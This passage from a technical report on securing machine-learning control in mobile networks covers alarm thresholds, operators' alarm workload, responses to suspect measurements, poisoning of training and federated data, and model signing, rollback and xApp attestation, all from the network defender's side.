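Setting a threshold that only one in 10,000 records should exceed takes a lot of data. A cell with 50 phones produces 180,000 phone records an hour, of which 18 should exceed the threshold, just enough for a rough estimate. A screen that scores the cell itself once a second produces only 3,600 scores an hour, which is too few, so it needs data pooled from several hours or several cells.

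With pooling, one threshold may suit some cells much better than others. *Privacy-Preserving Intent Fulfilment and Assurance for 6G RAN* (2026) tested a single per-cell threshold across different categories. The network as a whole met its false positive target, but categories with more variable data had far more false flags than the target allowed. A second alarm, which responded to the share of flags within a category, saturated on three of the four networks because normal data alone pushed that share to its ceiling. An operator should therefore check the false positive rate for each type of cell as well as the average.

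*Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) analysed equipment alarms from 10,648 cells, supplied by three vendors, in a live 4G network in South Asia. Cells were inactive 4.3 times as long on weekends as on weekdays. One vendor's cells averaged 85 minutes of inactivity a day and another's 49, and regional averages ranged from 36 to 113 minutes. The operator had used fixed thresholds set by hand. According to the paper, these missed serious faults at busy times and led to unnecessary engineer visits at quiet times.

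The researchers trained a model to set the thresholds by hour, weekday, vendor and region, and to retrain on new data each day. Their results show that this is possible, but not that it produces better alarms. There was no record of the right thresholds, so they calculated target values from percentiles of the cells' own behaviour and tested how closely the model matched them. They didn't report how many faults the new thresholds would have caught or how many journeys they would have saved.

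According to *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), a survey, 3GPP's rules for managing machine learning allow automatic retraining when a model's performance drops. In Open RAN, the slower controller monitors deployed xApps and determines when their models need retraining. Automatic updates suit ordinary drift, but manipulation can also reduce a model's accuracy. If the network updates itself using the manipulated data, it will come to treat them as normal. Someone should find out why the accuracy fell before the new threshold or model goes into use.

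### How many alarms can people handle?

Telecom operators already receive many alarms, mostly about faults. Cellular networks can easily generate tens of thousands of alarm events a day, according to *Alarm Prioritization and Diagnosis for Cellular Networks* (2015), and not all of them indicate real trouble. The equipment maker Nokia reports in *One step closer to making the dream of autonomous alarm correlation come true* that engineers at Vodafone Germany faced between 10,000 and 300,000 a day. The software company Totogi (2026) claims that an unnamed large operator had more than 1.2 million a week, or about 171,000 a day. Both companies sell products that reduce alarms, so they have a reason to choose striking cases, but the three figures are broadly consistent.

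Operators don't appear to have published how many alarms their screens for manipulated data raise. If one million phones each sent a report every second, a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce 8.64 million false alarms a day, nearly 29 times the highest figure for Vodafone Germany. People could review only a tiny fraction of them.

The best measurements of security alerts come from a research computing centre. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois collected between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and from 2020 a program handled some of them automatically. Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks, while at least 27% came from failed attempts.

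Another 49% were what Yang and colleagues call benign triggers, which are correct alerts with an innocent explanation. A mobile network would have these too. For example, when engineers run a load test on a cell, its throughput jumps, and the screen correctly flags the jump as unusual. No improvement in the model would remove such alarms, but a calendar of planned tests might. The centre also missed attacks despite all the alerts. The network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

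Axelsson concluded that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms were false. He had no experiments on security staff, so he based this on research on power stations and factories.

A later experiment had less dramatic results. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (2023), volunteers recruited mainly through computing courses and mailing lists at a US university judged simulated alarms about suspicious logins. In one group, 25 of the 50 alarms were false, and in the other, 43 were. The results cover 51 people.

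| Median result | Half the alarms false | 86% of the alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of the alarms passed on | 80% | 33% |
| Time for all alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant, so there was no sign that more false alarms made people miss attacks. Most of the drop in precision again comes from the base rate rather than poorer judgement. The first group escalated about a fifth of its false alarms. If the second group had done the same, its precision would still have fallen to about 40%, because it had only seven true alarms to find. On average, each group judged about three-quarters of its alarms correctly.

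The extra time is the clearer drawback. People in the second group took an average of 21.4 seconds per alarm. At that speed, the 4,745 daily flags from the 500 phones would take about 28 hours to review, which is full-time work for three to four people. Judging a strange throughput figure would probably take much longer than judging a login. The sessions lasted about an hour, so the experiment didn't measure how months of mostly false alarms affect attention.

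A team can reduce its workload without changing the detector. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of intrusion detection rules at security centres, found that rules caused significantly more work if they lacked throttling, which limits repeated alerts, or if they matched very general signs of an attack. Applying better design principles at one centre reduced the work while maintaining coverage. In the phone example, if each strange record caused ten flags in a row because of the overlapping windows, grouping them would turn 4,320 flags into 432 cases.

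A team can also start from the number of false alarms it can handle. If it can review 100 a day from the 500 phones, the screen needs a false positive rate of about one in 432,000. Proving that a screen achieves this takes a long test, because at that rate the test would need more than four million genuine records to produce even ten false alarms. A short laboratory run with no false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the team could handle the screen's false alarms on a live network.

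### Alarms that an attacker provokes

An attacker may want the screen to raise false alarms. Axelsson mentions security advice, which he traces to 1948, that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during a building's normal working hours, because the guards are used to false alarms at those hours and less likely to react. In a network, an attacker could cause many harmless anomalies, wait until the staff stop investigating or raise the threshold, and then send the harmful false reports.

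An attacker can also exploit automatic responses by trying to get honest data discarded. If a jammer disturbs a competitor's cell, a screen may drop the phones' true reports of poor reception as anomalies, leaving the steering model with outdated information about that cell. With MARRS, a dishonest cell might be able to make its neighbours look suspicious as well as itself, because its figures enter the average that MARRS uses to judge every other cell.

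Neither the MARRS test nor the LSTM test included an attacker trying to provoke false alarms, so we don't know how well such an attack would work against either system. If attackers can provoke alarms, more honest data will be flagged, and each flag is less likely to be right. A false alarm also does more harm when an attacker times it for the worst moment. Under the cost rule, both are reasons to require more evidence before blocking a cell, preferably from a source the attacker can't influence, such as a stolen-key report or measurements by another company's equipment.

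A surge of flags deserves attention even when each flag is false. If a hundred phones in one cell suddenly look abnormal and no concert, outage or upgrade explains it, someone may be interfering with the radio signal or testing how the screen reacts. In that case, raising the threshold to reduce the alarms would help the attacker.

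## What should the network do with a suspect input, and what does checking cost?

A network can respond to a suspect input in many ways, from writing a log entry to cutting off a base station. Stronger responses stop more manipulation but do more harm when the input is genuine. Checking inputs also takes time and energy, even when it finds nothing.

### Logging, dropping and replacing records

The mildest response is to log a suspect record and use it anyway. A false alarm then wastes only a little storage, but a manipulated record still reaches the model. Logging alone suits new checks whose error rate the operator doesn't yet know, and slow decisions that an engineer reviews, such as maintenance planning.

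The network can instead drop the record. If the alarm was false, the model loses a genuine measurement, and something has to fill the gap. The O-RAN SC's steering forecaster, for example, needs a value for every recent time step. An application that reads only the newest row in the database may keep using the previous value with no sign that it is out of date. One missing record hardly matters, but false alarms tend to come in runs, which could leave a model working from old data for half a minute.

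The network can replace a suspect record with the last trusted value and stop using that value after a set time. This is the simplest replacement, but it can make congestion worse after a false alarm. If the record looked suspect only because a crowd had just arrived, the old value will describe a quiet cell, and the model that steers phones between cells may send more phones there.

An estimate can be more accurate. In the earlier invented example, the autoencoder rebuilt a falsified throughput of 0.90 as 0.58, which would have been a good replacement because the true value was 0.55. But if 0.90 had been the true value, the replacement would have been 36% too low.

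Another option is to keep the record and change how the network interprets it. Kakani, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating ML-Driven Adversarial Attacks on xApps Using Dynamic Defense Mechanisms*, built a defence xApp that combines anomaly detection with the outputs of several neural networks. On an open-source testbed, a malicious xApp altered measurements and reduced another xApp's detection accuracy from 92% to 16%. The defence restored accuracy to as much as 84%, which still leaves twice as many errors as before the attack. These figures describe performance under attack, so they don't show how often the defence makes a correct answer wrong when the data is genuine.

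### Falling back to conventional rules

If many inputs look suspect, the network can switch from the learned model to a conventional algorithm. To steer phones between cells, it could use a rule that moves a phone when a neighbouring cell's signal is clearly stronger than its current cell's. If the alarm is false, the operator loses the benefit of the model. Phones stay connected, but they may crowd onto a strong cell that is already busy.

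The fallback should use different data from the model it replaces. A rule based on phones' signal measurements would protect against a cell that reports inflated throughput, but not against phones that report false measurements.

The program that decides when the network should switch to a fallback also relies on measurements. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies this problem mathematically and in simulation. In the simulation, a learned model balances load across a ring of six cells, and a monitor hands control to a fallback when load gets too close to an unsafe level. The monitor reads eight measurements, six derived from phones' reports and two from counters inside the base stations.

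An attacker who controls only two of the phone-derived measurements can make an overloaded network indistinguishable from a healthy one. The two states differ in four measurements, and the attacker changes two of them to the values a healthy network would produce. The monitor receives two measurements that indicate overload and two that indicate health, and either pair could be false. A better detector wouldn't help, because both explanations fit the data equally well.

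A monitor that accepted the healthy explanation never switched to the fallback, and the load passed the safe limit at step 16. A more cautious monitor switched whenever any explanation that fitted the data put the load too close to the limit. It switched at step 13 and kept the load below 58% of the limit. But an attacker can force this monitor to switch at any time, so the operator loses the model's benefit instead of suffering an overload.

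Adding a third counter inside the base stations let the monitor work out the state of the network from the counters alone, even if all six phone-derived measurements were false. This is a strong argument for using measurements that phones can't write, although such measurements don't help against a dishonest base station. The attack also requires very accurate knowledge of the network. When the attacker's model of it was wrong by 1%, the monitor detected the attack in 92% of random trials. These results come from a simplified linear model, and a real network would be harder for both sides to predict.

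A fallback also has to happen quickly. Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, simulated 150 new control models that took over just as network conditions changed. When the network kept the new model, the total shortfall in service averaged 47.02 on the paper's scale. Returning to the old model when performance crossed a threshold reduced this to 20.53. When the command to return arrived five control steps late, the shortfall was 46.29, almost as high as with no return at all. Switching gradually between the models worked better, with a shortfall of 7.57 without delay and 34.97 with a five-step delay. The steps have no fixed length, so the results don't give a deadline in milliseconds.

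Kumar therefore recommends that each device keep a simple fallback it can start without waiting for a command, which also protects against an attacker who blocks the command. *The OCUDU dApp Platform* (2026) describes a similar fallback for applications on the base station itself. If a processor is too slow, the fallback takes over within the current transmission slot, which lasts a millisecond or less. The software also counts fallbacks by cause, and an operator could use these counts to notice that someone was forcing the network into fallback.

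### Limiting or blocking a source

When suspicion falls on a particular source, the network can reduce that source's influence without ignoring it. One way is to mix its reports with its past average. Suppose the cell with the 5,000,000 forecast in the steering example normally has a forecast of 1,800,000. If the network gives the new figure a weight of one quarter, the result is:

0.25 × 5,000,000 + 0.75 × 1,800,000 = 2,600,000

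This is still well above the serving cell's 2,000,000, so the phone moves. A large enough exaggeration can overcome any fixed weight, but it can't overcome a cap. If the network limits the suspect cell to 10% above its usual forecast, the figure can't exceed 1,980,000, and the phone stays where it is. If the alarm was false, the phone misses a faster cell but keeps its present service.

Al-Eryani's analysis gives some support for caps. On a scale where a deviation of 1 means overload, the simulated network could tolerate an influence of about 0.13 on every phone-derived measurement at once, but not an influence of 1. An operator could calculate this limit for its own network and set its caps to match.

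*Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* suggests restricting a suspect xApp's access according to its risk level. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) proposes temporarily removing a suspect application from the control loops while monitoring it. If the suspicion is wrong, the network loses that application's decisions for a while, so the operator needs a fallback for important ones.

Blocking a base station's E2 link is more drastic. The cell can still serve phones, but the controller can no longer monitor or direct it. Some procedures may also stall. According to Mayhoub and colleagues, a base station unit can pause a local procedure while it waits for the controller to answer an E2 message. If the controller has blocked the unit, no answer will come, so the unit needs a timeout and a default action.

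Blocking can also disconnect an honest cell, because the screen detects only that the cell's data are false, not that someone on the link altered them. Blocking stops the false data but lets the attacker disconnect any cell whose reports they can change. Before blocking a cell, the operator should check whether the link's encryption and certificates are working.

The last response is to call a human, who can telephone the cell's owner or check whether engineers have just upgraded it. A false alarm takes up staff time, and if the network waits for an answer before acting, a genuine attack continues in the meantime. It is better for the network to take a temporary step at once and for a person to decide whether to make it permanent. For example, a block could expire after ten minutes unless an engineer renews it. Staff will also need to know why the screen flagged an input. Alimohammadi and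 colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to explain why their neural network raises a flag, which could make operators trust it less.

### A graded policy

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose an example policy that combines three of these responses. It sorts flagged measurements by the size of the deviation:

| Deviation | Drop the data | Report it | Block the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Yes | No | No |
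| Moderate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The report can go to a person or to the operator's management software. The operator can change the policy without retraining the screen and treat some sources differently from others. The paper doesn't define the boundaries between sizes.

The policy is a sensible starting point because it reserves the most disruptive response for the most extreme data. Its main weakness is that it does not report small deviations. If a business partner's cell sent slightly exaggerated data all year, the network would drop the flagged records but never report the cell. An operator could fix this by also reporting any source that produces many small deviations.

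The researchers tested only dropping, because the other responses wouldn't change the screen's detection figures. In their separate test of malicious E2 messages, they avoided blocking because it would have cut off the malicious units within seconds and ended the experiment. Their results therefore don't show how a network performs after a mistaken block, or how well a steering model works with gaps in its data.

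The right response also depends on what the data are for. The same group's earlier paper, *KPI Poisoning*, rates the possible harm from false measurements as moderate for service guarantees on network slices but severe for energy saving. If a false report makes a busy cell look empty, the network might switch it off. The safe response to suspect data is to leave the cell on, because a false alarm then only wastes electricity.

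### Screened and raw data

In Alimohammadi and colleagues' design, most xApps read screened measurements from the shared database. Reports usually arrive once a second, so the short delay from screening makes little difference to these applications. An xApp with a very tight deadline can read the raw reports instead, which avoids the delay but loses the protection of screening. The inspector that searches E2 messages for known attacks still checks these reports, because it runs before the two paths divide.

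The operator decides which xApps may use the raw path and should keep the list short, since a developer could ask for raw data just to make an xApp respond faster. The two paths can also lead to conflicting decisions. If a cell reports inflated throughput, an xApp using screened data might ignore the report while one using raw data sends phones to that cell. A simple range check on the raw path would at least remove impossible values.

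### How long the checks take

The researchers measured the delay by running, with and without the two input checks, an xApp that looks for malicious handovers. It completed 100 one-second control loops in each of ten runs. The table shows the average delays, with the longest in brackets.

| Source of delay | 50 phones | 500 phones |
|---|---|---|
| E2 message inspection | 0.13 ms (0.62) | 1.52 ms (5.91) |
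| Screening for false measurements | 7.10 ms (7.72) | 74.17 ms (78.36) |
| Total delay before the xApp gets its data | 7.31 ms (8.12) | 76.74 ms (79.47) |

The total time is 0.7% of a one-second loop with 50 phones and 7.7% with 500. The xApp was idle for much of each second, so it started slightly later but still finished on time.

Nearly all the delay comes from the screening, which takes about 0.15 ms per record. Each phone adds one record per second, so screening takes about 7.5 ms for 50 phones and 75 ms for 500. The researchers expect the delay to keep growing roughly in proportion, which would mean about 150 ms for 1,000 phones, but they didn't test more than 500.

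A 10 ms loop is much harder to protect. Checking 50 phones would use almost three-quarters of that time, and checking 500 would take more than seven times as long as the loop. The faster convolutional network from the same study, at 0.05 ms per record, could screen 50 phones in about 2.5 ms but would still need 25 ms for 500. The operator could split the work among several processors, or screen only the phones that the next decision concerns. The test server used a processor model from 2013, so newer hardware should be faster.

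The checks can't use the whole loop. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that making a decision and carrying it out also take time, and suggests matching the depth of checking to the time that remains. In *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), just delivering a new setting to the base station took a median of 264.7 ms. The testbed's base station got new settings by periodically reloading a file, which is slow, and a real E2 link could be much faster. With the file method, delivery and the checks for 500 phones would together use about a third of a one-second loop.

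### What a defence costs in energy

*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the energy used by Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence against poisoned training data. This defence divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers, so each poisoned example can directly affect only one model.

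Despite the paper's title, the experiment used images, not network data. The researchers used desktop PCs to train an image classifier, ResNet-32, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures. They measured the energy with a program that estimates the power each process uses.

With 5% of the data poisoned, splitting the data into 500 parts instead of 15 used over 200 watt-hours more energy, an increase of more than 10%. The share of poisoned data did not clearly affect energy use, which makes sense because the computer processes false and genuine examples the same way.

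The 10% figure is the difference in energy use between two versions of the same defence. The researchers didn't report how much energy an undefended model used, so the figure doesn't show how much energy the defence adds. Few operators would choose the version that used more energy, because its accuracy was only about 50%, compared with over 80% for the version with 15 parts. The experiment shows that a poor choice of settings can waste energy, but it is little help in predicting an operator's electricity bill.

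Screening live measurements probably uses little energy. At 74 ms of work per second for 500 phones, one processor core would be busy about 7% of the time. If the core draws 15 watts when busy, it would use about 27 watt-hours a day for screening. Retraining many models every night could use far more. Losada and colleagues warn that an attacker might vary their methods to make the defences use as much energy as possible, or study a system's power use to work out which defence it is running.

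## How are training data and the model itself kept intact?

Screening protects the decision a model is about to make. But operators also store many of the measurements that pass the screen and later train new models on them, so a false measurement can affect every decision those models make. Operators therefore have to clean the training data, test each new model before using it, and make sure nobody changes it afterwards.

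### The abnormal-phone rule

Under 3GPP's 5G standards, the network data analytics function (NWDAF) looks for phones that behave abnormally and may delete from its training data whatever it collected on them during that behavior. It may then train a new model without those data and send it to the functions that subscribed to the old one.

3GPP's *UE related analytics* describes how the NWDAF judges a phone:

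1. A core function asks for reports on abnormal behaviour by one phone, a group of phones or any phone in an area. It specifies the kinds of behaviour it wants to know about and can set a threshold for each.
2. The NWDAF collects data on where the phones go, how often they connect and how much traffic they send. The data come from other core functions, the operator's management system and outside applications such as firewalls.
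3. The NWDAF compares each phone with its expected behaviour. A smart electricity meter, for example, should stay in one place and transmit at set times. The NWDAF can also compare a phone with others of the same model.
4. The NWDAF gives each kind of abnormal behaviour a severity level and reports the phone if the level crosses the threshold.

The standard lists eight kinds of abnormal behaviour, including an unexpected location, repeated switching between neighbouring cells, unusually large data flows and suspected participation in an attack on another computer. The list is meant to identify stolen phones and phones running malicious software, and it doesn't cover false measurements. A phone that stays at home, uses a normal amount of data and reports false signal strengths would probably go unnoticed, unless its reports made the network keep moving it between cells.

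The rule's main weakness is that it relies on another model's output. The standard suggests that the NWDAF could train a classifier to recognise abnormal phones, partly using problems that outside applications have reported. If those reports are false, the classifier may keep data from a hijacked phone and delete data from an uncompromised one.

Even an uncorrupted classifier can remove useful data. According to the standard, a stationary phone may switch repeatedly between cells because radio coverage fluctuates. If the NWDAF deletes the data from such phones, a model that manages handovers will learn little about the places where handovers are most difficult. An operator could reduce this risk by moving suspect data to separate storage, so that engineers can restore any data removed by mistake.

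The rule also doesn't cover base stations, so false figures from a cell stay in the training set. To save signalling capacity, the NWDAF can collect data from only a sample of phones, so it may never check some of them.

### Other ways to clean training data

Losada and colleagues list several filters that don't depend on a phone's general behaviour. One removes records that lie far from the centre of their class. In a fault model, for example, most records labelled "overheating" should contain high temperatures, so the filter would remove one with a normal temperature. Another compares each record with its nearest neighbours. If nine similar records have the label "congestion" and the tenth has "hardware fault", the filter removes or relabels the tenth. Both filters can mishandle rare faults, because a genuine fault that occurs twice a year may look like a labelling error.

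An operator can check doubtful records against a clean reference set, which it could build from measurements by its own test phones at known locations. The set would probably be small and would need regular updates, because measurements taken before a software upgrade or a new housing estate could make accurate records look false.

The operator can also split the data among several models, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, the defence whose energy use Losada and colleagues measured. Their test on images used a hash, a short code calculated from an image's contents, to assign each image to a part of the data, so an attacker who added an image couldn't change where the others went.

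The models vote on the answer. If all 15 models in the researchers' preferred version would otherwise give the correct answer, seven added images can change at most seven votes, and the correct answer still wins by eight to seven. In the experiment, however, the attacker poisoned at least 2,500 of the 50,000 training images (5%), or about 167 in each part, which is too many for this guarantee to apply.

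The defence still worked fairly well. Accuracy stayed around 80% as the poisoned share rose from 5% to 40%. The model misclassified less than 1% of the targeted images until the poisoned share exceeded 15%, but misclassified 28% of them when the share reached 40%.

A network operator could adapt the method by assigning data by source instead of by content. If all of a cell's records go to the same part, a cell that sends false records can corrupt only one of the 15 models, however many it sends. The drawback is that each model learns from fewer cells.

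### Testing a retrained model

According to a draft of 3GPP's rules for managing machine learning, a retrained model takes the same type of input and produces the same type of output as the old one, although its parameters may differ. It can therefore replace the old model without changes to the rest of the network, but operators can't tell from the output's format whether it has started to make worse decisions.

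ETSI says that operators may need a separate test bed for new models because telecom networks are critical infrastructure. While a model is in training or evaluation, it has no connection to the systems that would act on its output. Models that keep learning during operation are harder to test because their parameters keep changing after an evaluation, so ETSI expects their evaluation to continue outside the test bed.

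3GPP also allows the NWDAF to check a model's accuracy. A draft change to the analytics specification describes how the NWDAF compares predictions with data on what actually happened. But a cell that reports false training data can also falsify the later measurements, which would make a poisoned forecast appear accurate.

The operator should therefore test a new model on data that the suspected sources didn't supply. It can also run the old and new models on the same past cases and look for patterns in their disagreements. Suppose they disagree on 300 of 10,000 handovers. Ordinary retraining may explain this if the disagreements are spread over the whole network, but if the new model sends 200 of those 300 phones to one partner's cells, an engineer should investigate before the model goes into use.

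### Slow poisoning

Comparing each model only with the previous one can miss an attack that takes many small steps. In slow poisoning, an attacker submits data that are slightly wrong but close enough to normal to pass screening. Training on these data slightly shifts what the model classifies as normal, so the attacker can submit data that are further from normal the next time.

In an invented example, an operator screens a cell's throughput reports and retrains the screen every night on the reports it accepted that day. The screen flags any throughput more than 10% above or below the average it has learned. The cell always falsely reports 8% above the current average, so its reports pass. The learned average is 8% too high after one night and 17% too high after two, and it has roughly doubled after nine.

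Honest data can prevent this if they go into the same average. Let s be the attacker's share of the data, m the current average and 1 the true value, which honest cells keep reporting. After the next retraining, the average is:

new average = (1 − s) + s × 1.08 × m

The average levels off at about 0.9% above the true value if the attacker supplies 10% of the data, and at about 8.7% above it if the attacker supplies half. But if the attacker's share exceeds about 56%, the average eventually rises so far that the screen rejects honest reports as too low and learns only from the attacker's reports. With a share of 60%, this happens after four nights.

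If every cell has its own screen, the screen can learn that cell's usual behavior more closely, but the cell's owner supplies most or all of the data that define what is normal.

In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied how slow poisoning affects a detector of unusual traffic on an internet backbone. The detector learned from recent traffic, so an attacker could add slightly more junk traffic each week until the detector accepted a later attack as normal. The researchers called this a "boiling frog" attack and proposed a detector based on robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values.

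It is unclear how well newer detectors would perform. Alimohammadi and colleagues trained their screen only once before the live test, so the results don't show how repeated retraining would affect it.

One defence is to compare each new model with a fixed older version as well as the latest one. In the example, a 20% limit on the total change would stop the attack on the third night. Genuine growth in traffic would eventually reach the limit too, and an engineer would then have to approve a new fixed version.

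### Training across several analytics functions

Operators sometimes can't gather all their training data in one place, for example because of privacy rules. Federated learning lets several participants train a model together without sharing their raw data. 3GPP's *TS 23.288 V19.1.0* (2024) describes how this works among several NWDAFs. One acts as the server and sends an initial model to the others, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update. The server combines the updates into a new model, and the process can repeat.

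In federated training, a server may receive false updates from dishonest clients or harmful ones from honest clients whose data someone has poisoned. The server can't clean the data itself because it never receives the raw data. 3GPP refers to a procedure for checking that the server has permission to start training with the clients, but this doesn't show that their updates are sound. The function that makes predictions with the model receives no indication of whether the training was federated.

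How the server combines the updates therefore matters a great deal. Suppose five clients suggest these values for one of the model's parameters:

1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 9.0

The mean is 13.0 / 5 = 2.6, which is far from what any of the first four clients sent. The median, the middle value when the numbers are sorted, is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the last client had sent 9,000. A server can take the median separately for each parameter. It could also use a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. Here that gives (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3, or about 1.03.

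*SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on federated learning and defences against them, calls such methods robust aggregation and distinguishes them from outlier detection, which removes suspicious updates before the server combines the rest. Robust aggregation usually assumes that most participants are honest. For a rule that selects a single update from n participants, the survey gives the condition that the number of attackers, f, must satisfy:

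f < n/2 − 1

The rule can tolerate one attacker with five clients and three with ten. An operator may have only a handful of NWDAFs, so one or two compromised clients could exceed that limit.

Medians can also fail when attackers are a minority. If three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, two attackers can move the median from 1.0 to 1.1 by both sending 1.1, which is within the honest range. They can do the same in the next round. *XFED* (2026) reports attacks that got past medians, trimmed means and related rules in some tests, even though the malicious participants didn't coordinate.

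Honest differences between clients cause another problem. If three rural clients suggest 0.5 for a parameter and two city clients suggest 2.0, the median is 0.5 and the city clients have no influence on it. The mean would be 1.1, which might suit neither group. Separate models for rural and urban areas would probably work better, but each would have fewer clients and so less protection against a dishonest one.

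Some privacy measures make these defences harder to use. *Decentralised Robust Security Analytics Enablers Rel. A* (Argyriou and Karamatskou, 2024), a report from an EU research project, suggests multiparty computation, which lets participants calculate a joint result without revealing their individual contributions. A server that can't read the individual updates can't simply take their median, so it needs a more complex protocol.

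3GPP's 2024 draft also covers vertical federated learning, in which participants hold different kinds of data about the same phones. The participants can include applications outside the operator's network. For instance, an operator might know how a phone moves, while a video company knows how well its streams play. Taking a median helps little here because no other participant has the same kind of data to compare with the video company's contribution.

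### Experiments with federated learning in networks

*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) tested poisoning in a simulated network of vehicles that trained anomaly detectors together without a central server. The researchers flipped the labels in some vehicles' training data, so that normal examples were labeled as anomalies and anomalies as normal. When they flipped every label at the 70 vehicles that had been most accurate on their own, average accuracy fell to 53.14%, little better than guessing. The errors also spread to vehicles several links away.

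This is close to a worst case because the researchers chose the most accurate vehicles. Flipping labels at inaccurate ones can improve detection, since a detector that is right 30% of the time becomes right 70% of the time if it reverses every answer. The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker might not know which vehicles to choose. Argyriou and Karamatskou also point out that the effect of poisoning depends on how many clients the attacker reaches.

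Defences can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) compared methods for forecasting mobile traffic in Milan. One method, DP-RSA, combines a robust way of merging updates with random noise that protects privacy, and the noise made its forecasts less accurate. The paper's own method adjusts the level of privacy during training and was more accurate than DP-RSA. An operator choosing among such methods should check their accuracy on clean data as well as under attack, since its network will probably not be under attack most of the time.

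### Signing and storing a model

Once a model has passed its tests, the operator needs to make sure that the network runs that model and not an altered copy. To do this, the operator calculates a hash of the model file and uses a private key to create a digital signature of the hash. Before loading the model, the receiving system recalculates the hash and verifies the signature. If someone has changed even one parameter, the hashes won't match.

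A model should be signed only after it has been tested. If the training system signs every model automatically, an attacker who controls that system can get a valid signature for a poisoned one. The operator should also verify the signature each time it loads the model, because someone could alter the file in storage after it has arrived intact.

The standards cover only part of this process. 3GPP's *Procedure for ML Model Provisioning* describes how the NWDAF's training part notifies a consumer that a retrained model is available. But 3GPP's list of NWDAF functions places the storage of pre-trained models and their delivery to the NWDAF outside 3GPP's scope, so operators and vendors have to protect those steps themselves.

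3GPP lets a training function list the vendors whose NWDAFs may retrieve its models. This restricts who can read a model, which is useful because an attacker with a copy can search for inputs that mislead it. But it doesn't prevent an approved vendor from leaking the model.

### Sending models to phones

Some models run on phones instead of in the network, so the operator's core, or an outside application that trains the model, has to send the model over the radio link. ETSI describes three routes for this. The control plane carries the signalling that manages a phone's connection, while the user plane carries ordinary data such as web pages and video.

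| Route | Protection | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control plane | The network's signalling security | The operator controls the transfer | Large models can crowd out normal signalling |
| User plane | Encryption between the model's supplier and the phone | It can carry large models | The operator can't inspect or control the model |
| Hybrid | Keys set up over the control plane protect a model sent over the user plane | It combines control with capacity | Operators and the model's owner have to share control of the keys |

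Sending even a small model to phones can burden the control plane. The LSTM screen from the earlier experiments has 131,076 parameters, which take up about half a megabyte at four bytes each, so sending it to a million phones would add more than 500 gigabytes of signalling.

As an example of the user plane's drawback, ETSI says that if an outside company sends phones a poor model for managing handovers, customers will blame the operator for dropped calls, even though the operator had no control over the model. In ETSI's outlines of the three methods, the phone reports a successful model transfer under the control-plane and hybrid methods but not under the user-plane method.

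The hybrid route therefore seems the most sensible for large models that affect the network. But all three routes protect the model only during transfer, so if the supplier trained it on poisoned data, the phone will still receive a poisoned model.

### Version records and rollback

When a new model causes trouble, the operator can return to an earlier one. This is technically simple because successive versions have the same input and output types, but it is difficult to decide how far back to go.

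In the earlier example of a key theft that happened on Monday and was discovered on Friday, the operator should return to the last model trained before the theft. The record for each version should include the sources of the training data, the model's hash, its test results, the training software and who approved it.

Slow poisoning makes it harder to choose how to recover because it may have no obvious starting date. The operator could test old versions of the model on a trusted reference set to find when their outputs began to shift. If that was six months ago, the last clean model may be badly out of date, and the operator might do better to run a conventional algorithm while training a new model on clean data.

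Attackers could also exploit rollback. An old model with a known weakness still has a valid signature, so someone who can trigger a rollback could bring the weakness back. The operator should keep a list of versions that are still safe, and check both the list and the signature before restoring a model.

### Attestation of running xApps

A signature check when a program starts doesn't show whether someone changes it later. Attestation repeats the check while the program is running. Alimohammadi and colleagues built a system for xApps that works as follows:

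1. Before deployment, the operator stores a trusted copy of the xApp's program as it should appear in memory.
2. The controller sends the running xApp a random number, called a seed.
3. The xApp uses the seed to calculate a fresh hash of its memory and returns the result.
4. The controller makes the same calculation from the trusted copy.
5. If the two hashes differ, the controller reports the xApp and may block it or withdraw its control privileges.

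Each check uses a new seed and requires a different answer, so an altered xApp cannot pass by resending an earlier correct one.

In tests on two versions of an xApp, with 8.5 and 16 megabytes of memory, another program injected code into the xApp's memory, and the system detected the change every time. After the first round, a check took about 0.67 milliseconds per megabyte, or roughly 6 milliseconds for the smaller version and 11 for the larger. The first round took longer, about 22 and 38 milliseconds, because the controller had to read the trusted copy from disk.

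The system repeated the check every five seconds. Checking the larger xApp takes about 0.2% of that time, and the researchers found no meaningful effect on another xApp's work. Checking fifty xApps of that size one after another would take the controller a little over half a second in every five.

Malicious code can still act between checks, since five seconds is long enough for 500 control loops of 10 milliseconds each. If the checks come at regular times, the code might remove itself just before the next one. More frequent checks at unpredictable times would help, and the operator could reserve them for xApps that can move phones or switch off cells.

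A more serious weakness is that the xApp calculates its own hash. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could keep an untouched copy of the program, use it to answer the controller and run malicious code elsewhere in memory. A security chip could make this harder, but the researchers didn't rely on one because controllers run on many kinds of cloud equipment with differing hardware protection. They suggest monitoring the xApp's behaviour as an additional check, although this can cause false alarms.

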